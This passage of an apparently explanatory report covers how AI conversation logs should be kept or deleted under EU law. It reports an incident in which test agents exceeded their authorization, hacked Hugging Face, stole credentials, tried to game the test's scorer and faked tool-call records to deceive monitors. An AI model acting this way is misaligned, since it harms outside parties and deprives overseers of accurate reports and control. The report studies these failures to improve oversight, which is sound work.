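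This protects the content from OpenAI's staff, but it lets the customer decide what evidence anyone else sees. OpenAI could suspend an account because of an alert and be unable to show an outsider the text that caused it. However, OpenAI may withdraw these protections from a customer, with notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. One of its encrypted options excludes human review "unless required by applicable law", an exception that can work only if someone can decrypt the logs.

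The same choice arises between the health assistant's operator and the woman. The table applies to a log that contains salted commitments and whose roots the operator has published.

| Who holds the content | What each party can prove | What each party can suppress |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with the keys | The operator can prove what the assistant's record says. The woman can prove only what she saved, with its salt. | The operator can destroy the key before she sues, though the log still shows that a conversation took place. |
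| The woman, with the salts | She can prove any part she chooses. The operator can prove nothing about the wording. | She can withhold or delete whatever hurts her case. |
| An independent custodian, with the key split three ways | Any two of the three can open the record and check it against the log. | The custodian can delete the ciphertext if it has the only copy. Any two can destroy their shares. |

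If the woman holds the content, she might show the court the assistant's answer but not her prompt, in which she had written that her pharmacist had already approved the ibuprofen. The operator could see from the log that a prompt existed and ask for it, but couldn't produce the text.

A custodian is the best choice for a dispute, because neither side can hide the record alone. The operator should also give the woman a copy of the ciphertext, so that the custodian can't destroy the record by deleting its own copy. Because the custodian can't read what it receives, a dishonest operator could deposit gibberish. The court would discover this when the decrypted text didn't match the commitment, but by then the answer might be gone. The woman's app could catch it earlier by occasionally asking the custodian for its share and opening a recent record while the conversation is still on her phone.

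## What the law requires to be kept and to be erased

Splitting a key controls who can open a conversation, but two EU laws govern how long anyone may keep it. The AI Act will require the makers and users of some AI systems to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. These requirements conflict less than they seem to, because the AI Act requires a record of events, which can contain very little about the people involved.

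### What the AI Act requires in a log

The logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, control access to essential services or form part of certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technology association, the logs have three purposes:

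- capturing events that could point to a new risk or a significant change to the system
- letting the provider assess how the system performs after it goes on sale
- letting the deployer monitor the system in use

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that offers the health assistant to its patients is a deployer. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can set a different period.

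Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in its Official Journal on 24 July and in force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The health assistant would probably fall under the later date if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval. If it gave only general health information, it might not be high-risk, in which case these articles wouldn't require a log.

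None of the three articles mentions prompts, reasoning traces or hidden states. The closest they come is a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the input data that produced a match, as well as the times of use, the reference database and the people who checked the result. Lawmakers required content here but only "events" elsewhere, which suggests that the general duty doesn't cover users' conversations.

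An operator may still need content to serve the first purpose, because nobody can spot dangerous advice from timestamps. But it could check the answers while the assistant is running and log only a score or an alert. This reading of the law is an inference, and no court has tested it because the duties haven't started yet.

### Two logging standards

The AI Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is a draft logging standard. National standards bodies began a formal review of it on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. If the EU then cites it in the Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding rules, but following the draft does not yet give an operator that protection.

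The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct, from the logs, enough of how a system was working to check two things. The first is whether the system matched the version on the market. A reference-only log works well for this check because the entry for the woman's question identifies the model by a hash of its weights. The operator could also add a plain hash of its standing instructions, which contain nothing about her.

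The other is whether the system stayed within its intended purpose, which commitments alone can't show. If the assistant is meant for questions about medicines but not for diagnosis, the log would need at least a topic label to show which of the two someone asked for.

CEN's draft also ties how long logs are kept to the harm that could occur. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must be kept long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause. For an assistant that advises on painkillers, some of which can damage the kidneys, this might mean years. But the rule applies to logs, so the operator could keep commitments and event data for that long and delete the conversations much sooner.

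The European draft builds on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, listed the standard as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left. By November, a project page from the German standards body DIN, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, cited "ISO/IEC 24970:2026". This suggests that ISO has published the standard but doesn't confirm it. DIN still listed the German version as a project.

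According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of the international standard requires logs to capture error codes, failed operations, retries, timestamps and component identifiers, with user IDs only "where privacy permits". Long-term storage is for logs that serve a legal or regulatory purpose. An outside party may receive logs only if it has permission, can keep them secure and will delete them when it no longer needs them. The summary does not mention prompts, reasoning traces or hidden states.

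### What the GDPR requires to be deleted

The GDPR imposes a duty to minimise data and a duty to delete it, called storage limitation. In its final blockchain guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB says organisations must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any legal retention period has expired. It says they should also consider each piece of data separately.

The AI Act's six-month minimum would therefore justify keeping the log for six months, but not the conversation if the Act doesn't require the operator to keep conversations. The operator needs another purpose for the sealed store, such as answering complaints, and a retention period that fits that purpose.

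The woman can also ask for deletion under Article 17, for example because she has withdrawn her consent. The operator may refuse to delete what it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. If she has already threatened to sue, the operator can probably keep the conversation for the case.

An operator can't use the design of its log as a reason to refuse erasure. The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If an operator puts a person's words directly into a hash chain and then finds that deleting them would break the chain, it is still responsible for deleting them.

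### What may stay behind

After an operator deletes the text and destroys the salt or key, its log may still hold a hash or a ciphertext. The table summarises how the blockchain guidelines treat what remains. The last cell for plain hashes follows from how hashes work.

| What stays in the log | While the text and any salt or key exist | After the operator destroys them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain | Anyone can still test guesses |
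| Salted or keyed hash | Personal data | Nobody should be able to link it to the original |
| Encrypted text | Personal data | Unreadable until someone breaks the encryption or finds a leaked key |
| "Perfectly hiding" commitment | Hides the text, but the operator can still open it | Useless, because nobody can recover or recognise the original |

The guidelines do not treat destroying a key as equivalent to deleting the ciphertext. The EDPB warns that if a blockchain keeps data forever, even the best encryption will become outdated, and it advises against putting encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. This is another reason to delete the ciphertext along with the key.

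The EDPB is less strict about what remains of a well-designed reference. It accepts that an organisation can answer an erasure request by making the data on the chain anonymous, if the remaining data does not directly identify the person and the organisation has erased everything elsewhere that someone could realistically use to identify them. The entry has then "lost all its semantics" and serves only to let people check the rest of the chain.

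For the woman's entry, the operator would have to delete the conversation, all seven salts and the link between the random conversation number and her account. Even that may not be enough, because a colleague who saw her at the keyboard could still recognise the entry by its exact time. The operator can't change the time later without breaking the chain. It could avoid the problem from the start by recording only the hour, or by storing the exact time and the tool names as separate salted commitments.

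### From public blockchains to a private log

Part of the EDPB's guidelines excludes blockchains that a single organisation generates and controls, though the EDPB says the protective measures could still be useful for them. An ordinary hash-chained log is even less like the public networks that the guidelines mainly address.

A private log carries less risk than a public blockchain because fewer people can read it. Its operator can also delete entries, whereas thousands of strangers may hold copies of a public blockchain. The operator therefore has less reason to leave anything behind after a deletion, and would have to explain why it needs an unbroken chain. The AI Act's logging duty might justify keeping one for the first six months, and a real prospect of lawsuits might justify keeping it longer. The EDPB recommends other tools to anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection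 against changes.

If the operator publishes its Merkle roots on a public blockchain, it can't remove them. A root that covers a hundred people's salted entries is a single number that doesn't describe any one of them, so it probably isn't personal data, though this is an inference. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB did not accept requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, so using a salted commitment doesn't by itself establish compliance.

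### When the same data is personal for one party and anonymous for another

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. On 4 September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on who must be able to identify that person for the information to count as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had run a compensation procedure for a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of their data to a third party under pseudonyms without telling them that it would.

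Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three conclusions. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for the recipient, who may be unable to tell whose it is. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, regardless of whether a later recipient can identify them. The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the definitions in the GDPR are identical.

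If the operator sends its log to an outside auditor who has no access to salts or accounts, the entries may be anonymous for the auditor. They are still personal data for the operator, which should have told the woman about recipients like the auditor when it collected her question.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turn the ruling into a test. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their name. A person is identifiable if someone else could do this by means they are reasonably likely to use. For the data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

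Several of the details matter for a log:

- **Outside help counts.** If a recipient could easily hire someone to identify people, this is one of the recipient's own means.
- **Lack of interest is a weak argument.** The EDPB warns against relying on a recipient having no motive, because motives change and people also identify others by accident.
- **A contract is not a law.** A recipient's promise not to turn embeddings back into text can support technical protection but can't replace it.
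- **Contractors share their client's position.** A company that stores the log on the operator's behalf has to treat it as personal data if it is personal data for the operator, even if the company couldn't identify anyone.
- **The answer can change.** Data that was anonymous becomes personal again if new methods make identification realistic. An operator that had called its noisy embeddings anonymous would have to reconsider because of the denoising attack, DAEI.

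### Testing for anonymity

Under the draft guidelines, data can safely count as anonymous if it meets three criteria. No Record Isolation means that no combination of values belongs to just one person. No Linkage, as the law firm Hunton summarises it, means that nobody can realistically link a person's record to a record about the same person in another dataset. No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data. Data that fails a criterion isn't automatically personal, but the organisation then has to check whether someone could identify a person.

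No Inference is the hardest to apply, because people can draw conclusions about almost anyone from general facts. The EDPB gives a test for separating those conclusions from ones that depend on a person's own data. Let *D* be a collection of conversations, *D′* the same collection without the woman's, and *A* the process that produces the record the operator wants to keep. Someone tries to infer her diagnosis from *A*(*D*) and from *A*(*D′*). If both attempts work equally well, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general, and the record doesn't count as being about her.

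Differential privacy limits the difference between these two results, so a summary of thousands of conversations, computed with a small ε, has a good chance of passing. A record computed from her conversation alone can't pass this way, because it wouldn't exist without that conversation.

### Four records from one conversation

The table applies the test to four things an operator might keep from the woman's question. "Detached" means the operator has deleted the text, the salt, the account link and everything else in the entry that could identify her.

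| Record | While the operator can link it to her | Once detached | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted commitment | Personal data | Probably anonymous | Official for the first answer, inference from official statements for the second |
| Embedding | Personal data | Treat like the text | Inference |
| Stored hidden states | Personal data | Treat like the text | Inference |
| Probe score | Personal data | Probably anonymous | Inference |

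A commitment made with a salted SHA-256 hash is not quite "perfectly hiding", but this shouldn't matter under the anonymity test, because the chance of anyone identifying the person by trying every salt is insignificant.

An outsider who sees only the log may be in the same position while the salt still exists. But the EDPB says a legal right to obtain additional information counts as a means someone is likely to use. The entry might be personal data for the outsider too if they could get a court to order the operator to open it.

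**Embedding.** An embedding can reveal at most the text it came from. Someone who found only the embedding of a question containing "I'm 47 and HIV-positive" might recover the whole question and still not know who asked it, because that description fits many people. But operators rarely keep just one embedding. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so one short message that contains a name and that an attacker can recover makes the whole collection personal data.

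Vectors also easily fail the first criterion. The EDPB expects identification to work best on individual records with many values and a lot of detail. An embedding with 1,536 precise numbers is an extreme case, and two different questions will almost never produce the same embedding.

Anyone with the model's weights, including the operator, could recover the woman's question from stored hidden states. The EDPB notes that most known identification methods need limited resources and that time and cost generally don't rule them out.

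Under the draft, a method counts as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, so it doesn't matter that a massive archive would take too long to recover. The draft therefore gives good support to the claim by Nikolaou and colleagues that stored hidden states deserve the same legal protection as prompts, although no regulator has confirmed it.

A probe's manipulation score of 0.02 is personal data as long as it is attached to a user's entry, because it describes her conversation and the operator might act on it. This is true even if the score is wrong, since a false alarm that leads the operator to suspend her account affects her just as much. She could ask for the score to be corrected.

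A score shared by thousands of conversations does not identify anyone on its own. Totals are usually safe too, except in small groups. The EDPB gives the example of a manager who learns that everyone in a team answered a survey and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The manager then knows what each of them thinks. Similarly, a clinic that learned that all five members of a therapy group had triggered a self-harm probe would know something about each member.

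These answers could still change. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, and in late November the EDPB's topic page, *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation*, did not list a final version. The law firm SKW Schwarz noted in July that EU negotiations on the GDPR had also touched on the definition of personal data. Even final guidelines only interpret the law, and courts can disagree with them.

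### When a court orders the content kept

A lawsuit can stop an operator from deleting conversations on schedule. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted to look for users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments, but the district judge upheld it in June.

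The order covered consumer accounts and many business customers. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers it doesn't store. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside.

In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample could include conversations from people who had no part in the dispute. Removing names gives limited protection when the conversations are about illnesses, jobs and families.

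EU regulators expect this kind of access too. One EDPB example describes a research institute that has a table of medical data, strong security and no plans to publish. The EDPB still counts courts and government authorities among those who could realistically obtain the table, along with hackers and people who receive it by mistake.

A court could still get into the sealed store despite the encryption, because a judge can order whoever holds the keys to use them. Even with a key split three ways, an order against the operator and the custodian is enough. An operator who destroyed a key after receiving such an order would be destroying evidence. But if the operator had already deleted her conversation and the salts on schedule, it could hand over only the log entry.

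## What an investigation loses when only references remain

Once an operator has deleted a conversation on schedule, its own engineers, like the court, have only the log entry. This is a serious problem if the assistant has a fault that nobody expected. Suppose the health assistant began sending users' medication lists to a website it had found on its own. The probes for factual error and manipulation might give low scores throughout, because nobody had built a probe for this. The commitments wouldn't help either, because nobody can check a deleted text for a new kind of fault.

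The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wants companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst cases. A break-in in July 2026 shows how much of such an investigation depends on saved text.

### The records behind two reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server for software packages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,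 2026). The investigation drew on about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at 10 million tokens each, all 1,300 would take up only about 52 GB as text. Reading them was more expensive than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that read the material, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

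Suppose OpenAI had kept a reference-only log instead of the text, with commitments to each trace and tool call, along with the time, the model version, the network address contacted and a few probe scores. The last column of the table is an inference, since nobody has tried the investigation without the text.

| Finding | How investigators reached it | With references and scores only |
|---|---|---|
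| About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, the rest GPT-5.6 Sol | The model used in each run | Survives, if someone can tell which runs were involved |
| When the activity began, peaked and stopped | Times rebuilt from transcripts | Survives, with more exact times |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A search of transcripts for the board's address | Partly survives, as unusual traffic to one server |
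| About 700 agents joined the attack | A model that read every transcript | Partly survives, as direct connections to Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in | Matching stolen credentials | Probably lost |
| Most attackers wanted to know how the test was scored | Reasoning traces | Lost |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | Reasoning traces | Lost |
| Some agents risked their own task to help others | Reasoning traces and messages | Lost |
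| At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls | Reasoning traces and actions | Lost |

The count of attackers would be too low because many agents reached Hugging Face through other companies' computers. The log would show a connection to the package server but no connections beyond it.

Credentials are an exception to the usual advice to salt hashes. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Unsalted hashes of the credentials would have allowed the same comparison, and credentials are normally too long and random to guess from a hash. But the logging software would have had to recognise each credential and hash it separately, because a salted commitment to a whole tool result can't be matched against a single credential.

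### Motive and knowledge

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after a model sorted the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classed about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the program that scored the test, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't have time to check the sorting carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

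OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. So the transcripts did not settle the question, but both sides can check them. The question also matters for prevention, because guarding the solutions more closely would do little to stop an agent that wants to fool the scorer.

The traces are clearer about what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An event log would show that the agent contacted Hugging Face, but not whether it knew this was unauthorized or had misunderstood its instructions.

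### A question that came up later

Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". An early search for deception missed this, but Wijk and colleagues found examples when they followed up on its results. They then wrote a search for tampering, which found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some cases.

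If OpenAI had given each transcript a deception score during the test and then deleted the text, the first search's mistake would have been permanent. Keeping only a summary could have caused the same problem, because the model that read the transcripts often described events from the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used a stolen credential to submit malicious code under a harmless label, and the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers could correct the account because they still had the original transcript.

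Hashes would not have exposed the fakes either, because the recorder would have hashed the false command and output, and every later check would have passed. The evidence was in the steps the agents took to set up the trick and in traces where they wrote that it had worked.

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, an operator could have detected the attack with automated scores and no long-term archive. OpenAI also ran another safeguard, an automatic reviewer of tool calls, on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI could run this test only because it had kept the transcripts.

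### Gaps that references would have filled

The transcripts recorded content but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. A good reference-only log would have included the times.

The researchers also had trouble finding out whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simpler search for the message board's address later produced a nearly complete set of 1,196. To check it, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the action for 93 of them.

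The investigators had to take OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because some agents had gained administrator access by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. A hash-chained log that the agents couldn't reach, with its root hashes published elsewhere, would have shown whether recorded entries had been changed or were missing from the sequence.

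### Why 30 days would have been too short

The problems began long before the attack. The table shows when a strict 30-day rule would have deleted the content from each date. It also includes a separate incident in which an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Content deleted |
|---|---|---|
| First file written by an agent to the package server | 20 April | 20 May |
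| First message to other agents | 12 May | 11 June |
| First internet access through the server | 26 May | 25 June |
| Files opened on the Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 July |
| Agents gain administrator access to the server | 26 June | 26 July |
| Main attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 10–12 August |

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By then, only references to the content from April and May would have remained. Those months matter because the agents had picked up some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI searched old reasoning traces and found that agents' sharing of unintended data with each other had risen sharply over one training run. To measure this, it needed either the traces or scores for that behaviour.

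Without a hold on deletion, the transcripts of the attack itself would have been gone by 12 August. The investigators discovered the faked tool calls during their last visit, which began on 15 August.

A hold on deletion would have saved more if it had started early. An internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access around 26 May. A hold that day would have preserved everything since 26 April, including the first message. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but a hold from that date would have reached back only to 28 May. On-call staff linked that alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. A hold should therefore start automatically, before anyone decides whether an alert is serious.

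OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, at least 44 days after it happened. The 30-day window would have closed on 18 July, so a hold would have helped only if something had triggered it by then.

### Internal tests can contain private data too

A privacy advocate could reply that ExploitGym was an internal test whose prompts were software puzzles, not questions from patients. OpenAI reports no impact on its customer data. A company could therefore keep full records of its training and evaluation runs and still delete its users' conversations. This is a good answer for most internal runs.

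The case for keeping all internal runs is weaker when agents can reach other people's systems. The agents at Hugging Face obtained production credentials, rows from private datasets and four private code repositories, and posted some private material to their message board. The people whose data they obtained were not OpenAI's users and had never agreed to take part in a test. Files from a Medicare portal could be at least as sensitive. If the agent opened them in a training or evaluation run, a rule to keep all internal runs would have preserved the evidence, possibly along with strangers' health information. The rule would not have covered the run if the agent was working for a user. In either case, transcripts like these belong in a sealed store, and the operator should remove outsiders' data once investigators no longer need it.

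The reply also fails for products that act on users' data. Suppose the woman lets the health assistant read her email and order her prescriptions, and it sends her medication list to the wrong website. The investigators need to know what the assistant read beforehand and what it wrote in its trace, and both probably mention HIV. Even complete records of the internal tests would not explain this failure if it never occurred in a test.

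Such failures may be rarer in products. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But products run far more often than tests, and users give them tasks that no tester has thought of.

### How far to trust a kept trace

Reasoning traces are less worth keeping if they don't reflect how the model reached its decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, it mentioned the hint in its trace only about a quarter of the time.

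A trace is therefore better evidence of what it contains than of what it leaves out. When an agent writes that an attack is outside its permission and then carries it out, an investigator has good reason to believe that the agent had the relevant information. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. The agents may have rarely tried to hide, or they may have done so without writing it down. The researchers say that their searches can't rule out stronger examples.

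The models were unusually frank in the traces from this incident. OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and a search for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. One possible reason is that an agent working for days has to write down much of its plan, whereas a hint in a short question can affect the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. Investigators could also compare what an agent wrote to itself with its messages and actions.

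The investigators could not run the strongest test, which is to change something in the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes too. OpenAI had shut down the main model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. An operator who keeps traces but makes the model unavailable can no longer check them.

Reasoning traces may become less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability (how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning) had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. This weakens the case for keeping only the traces, but messages, tool calls and results would still show what an agent did.

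### Three retention rules

The table compares three rules, using a 30-day window for the last.

| | Keep everything | Keep references only | Keep content for 30 days and hold it after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives and faked tool calls in July | Available | Lost | Available if the hold covers all the runs involved |
| Early activity in April and May | Available | Times and addresses only | April lost; May saved only by a hold soon after the first warning |
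| Medicare incident | Available | At most, a connection to the portal | Lost unless an alert came by 18 July |
| The woman's ordinary question | Kept indefinitely | Not kept | Deleted after 30 days, unless an alert holds it |
| Main weakness | One leak or court order can expose everyone | Nobody can ask a new question about the content | An alert can come too late or cover too little |

For internal training and evaluation, keeping everything in a sealed store is the best of the three options, with a separate process for removing outsiders' data. For an assistant that only answers questions, references may be enough if users can save their own answers. For an assistant that acts through other systems, such as one that orders prescriptions, the records need to include at least a temporary copy of the content.

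The right length for that window depends on how long problems go unnoticed. OpenAI connected its systems with the Hugging Face attack 69 days after the first message between agents and 91 days after the first file. A window of 100 days would have covered both, as well as the Medicare incident, but a few cases at one company are weak evidence for a general rule. A longer window also leaves more private conversations exposed to a leak.

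The hold must cover more than the conversation that triggered the alert. OpenAI first selected transcripts based on signs of intrusion and missed most of the relevant activity. A hold based on the same signs would have let the missed transcripts expire. It would be safer to hold every run that used the same server or credential, then release the unrelated ones after a review with a fixed deadline. Probes raise many false alarms, so without that deadline many harmless conversations would stay in the store.

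## Separating research access to hidden states from routine monitoring

A hold on deletion keeps conversations so that someone can read them later, and most of the users it affects will have had no part in the problem. The operator therefore has to decide who may open the sealed store. That decision is much easier if the operator separates research on hidden states from routine monitoring, which the same safety team might otherwise do with the same access.

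Routine monitoring checks every conversation for known problems. The model's hidden states are in memory while it answers a user, so a probe can compute its score then. Monitoring staff need only the scores, the alerts and the references in the log.

Research is needed when the probes have failed or nobody has built one. To find out why the health assistant sent medication lists to a strange website, a researcher has to read what it wrote beforehand and may have to study its hidden states, but a few hundred conversations will probably be enough.

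| | Routine monitoring | Research access |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations covered | All | A limited set, chosen for a stated purpose |
| What people see | Scores, alerts and log references | Text, and hidden states if the question needs them |
| Who has access | Safety staff, continuously | Named people, until a fixed date |
| What it can find | Problems that someone has built a test for | Problems that nobody expected |

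Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a day and the operator keeps each one for 30 days. Staff with standing access to the stored conversations could read any of the 30 million, while a researcher with permission to open 300 could read one in 100,000.

Anthropic already offers business customers part of this separation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can keep their logs in their own storage, under their own keys, and can choose fully automated review. The head of information security at Wells Fargo, a US bank, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic can run its existing tests on these logs, but a researcher who suspected a new kind of failure would presumably need the customer's permission to read them.

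### Why auditors ask for a model's internals

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) argues that auditors need more. White-box access to the weights, hidden states and gradients lets them attack the model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little further). For example, a gradient indicates which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, while a black-box auditor has to guess.

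Casper and colleagues also recommend access to the company's code, training data, documentation and internal test results. They want auditors to disclose what access they had, because otherwise nobody can tell how far to trust an audit that found no problems.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors should have. Such access works with any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help bad actors exploit the system. For a health assistant, it can also put users' privacy at risk.

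Dong and colleagues describe a threat from a "curious-but-honest" auditor, who has permission to see hidden states for safety work and follows the agreed procedure, but secretly saves them and later turns them back into text. This auditor never contacts the users or tampers with the model, so the operator would see nothing unusual.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because white-box access to a model doesn't require access to its users. An auditor who has the weights can write their own prompts and study the hidden states those prompts produce.

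| What the auditor receives | What it allows | What it can reveal about users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Tests of behaviour | Only what the model memorised in training |
| The weights as well | Stronger attacks, interpretation, fine-tuning | The same |
| Users' hidden states, without the weights | Running and training probes | Much of their everyday text, through a trained translator |
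| Users' hidden states and the weights | All of the above | Their text, often word for word |

Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports giving auditors the weights, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them hidden states from real conversations. Auditors need those states only if they can't reproduce the failure with other prompts.

### Why hidden states seldom need storing

Even when a researcher does need the hidden states from a real conversation, the operator can usually compute them again. The argument has four premises:

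1. The same tokens and the same weights produce the same hidden states, apart from rounding.
2. An operator that keeps conversations for research will keep the text, because researchers can rarely make sense of hidden states without it.
3. Research needs hidden states from a limited number of conversations, and it can wait for them.
4. Computing them for those conversations takes less space, and exposes fewer people, than storing them for everyone.

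If all four hold, the operator can discard hidden states as soon as the probes have read them.

A retired model's hidden states can be recomputed only if someone has kept its weights. Weights take up little storage. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, about as much as the hidden states from 15 medical consultations of 4,112 tokens each. The operator also needs the old software and chips that can run it. An operator that pays for a commercial model never has its weights or hidden states, so it can neither recompute the hidden states nor store them.

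The operator must also keep the exact input to every call. If software shortened a long conversation before passing it to the model, the full conversation would produce different hidden states. Keeping the token IDs is safest, because tokenizing the saved text again might divide the assistant's answer differently from how the model wrote it.

Rounding can change the last digits of the hidden states in a second run, which rarely matters to a probe. Differences between runs matter more if a faulty chip caused the failure, since a healthy chip wouldn't reproduce the fault. The logged probe score can help reveal such a difference. If the logged score is 0.02 and the new run gives 0.60, either the original computation went wrong or someone has the wrong text or weights.

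Anyone with the model's weights could use stored hidden states to recover text that the operator claims to have deleted. This weakens what looks like the best reason to store them, which is that the operator can't recompute them once it has deleted the woman's conversation. An operator who thinks a conversation is worth keeping for research should keep the text openly, for a stated period, rather than store the hidden states and treat them as something other than the text.

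Training a probe may take thousands of conversations. One layer's hidden states from 10,000 long consultations would fill about 340 GB, which is manageable to store for a few days. The training software could also process the conversations one at a time and keep only an average vector for each, or about 80 MB in total. Those averages still need protection because they resemble embeddings.

The argument fails when an operator has to retire a model during an investigation and can't keep the weights. The operator could then compute the hidden states for the conversations under investigation before deleting the weights, and put those states in the sealed store with the text.

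### Choosing the least sensitive data that will work

Most research on hidden states can start without real users. To study the medication-list failure, researchers could invent a patient, give the assistant a fake mailbox and see whether it contacts the website. If it does, they can examine every layer without asking anyone's permission.

Invented cases are of limited use because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, has studied this effect with OpenAI.

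Public text is free and more varied, but published chat transcripts can contain other people's names, illnesses or passwords. The researchers should still check what they download.

Volunteers who agree to share their conversations provide realistic data with a clear legal basis. But they may write more cautiously than usual, and they may differ from people who refuse. If the woman also mentioned her sister's diagnosis, she could consent only to the use of her own.

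Real conversations that triggered an alert are the most sensitive source, but sometimes the only useful one, because people can't invent examples of failures they haven't imagined. Researchers should use these conversations only as a last resort and explain why the other sources are inadequate.

### One request from start to finish

If the invented patients don't reproduce the failure, a researcher at the operator might ask to open 240 real conversations in which the assistant contacted the website.

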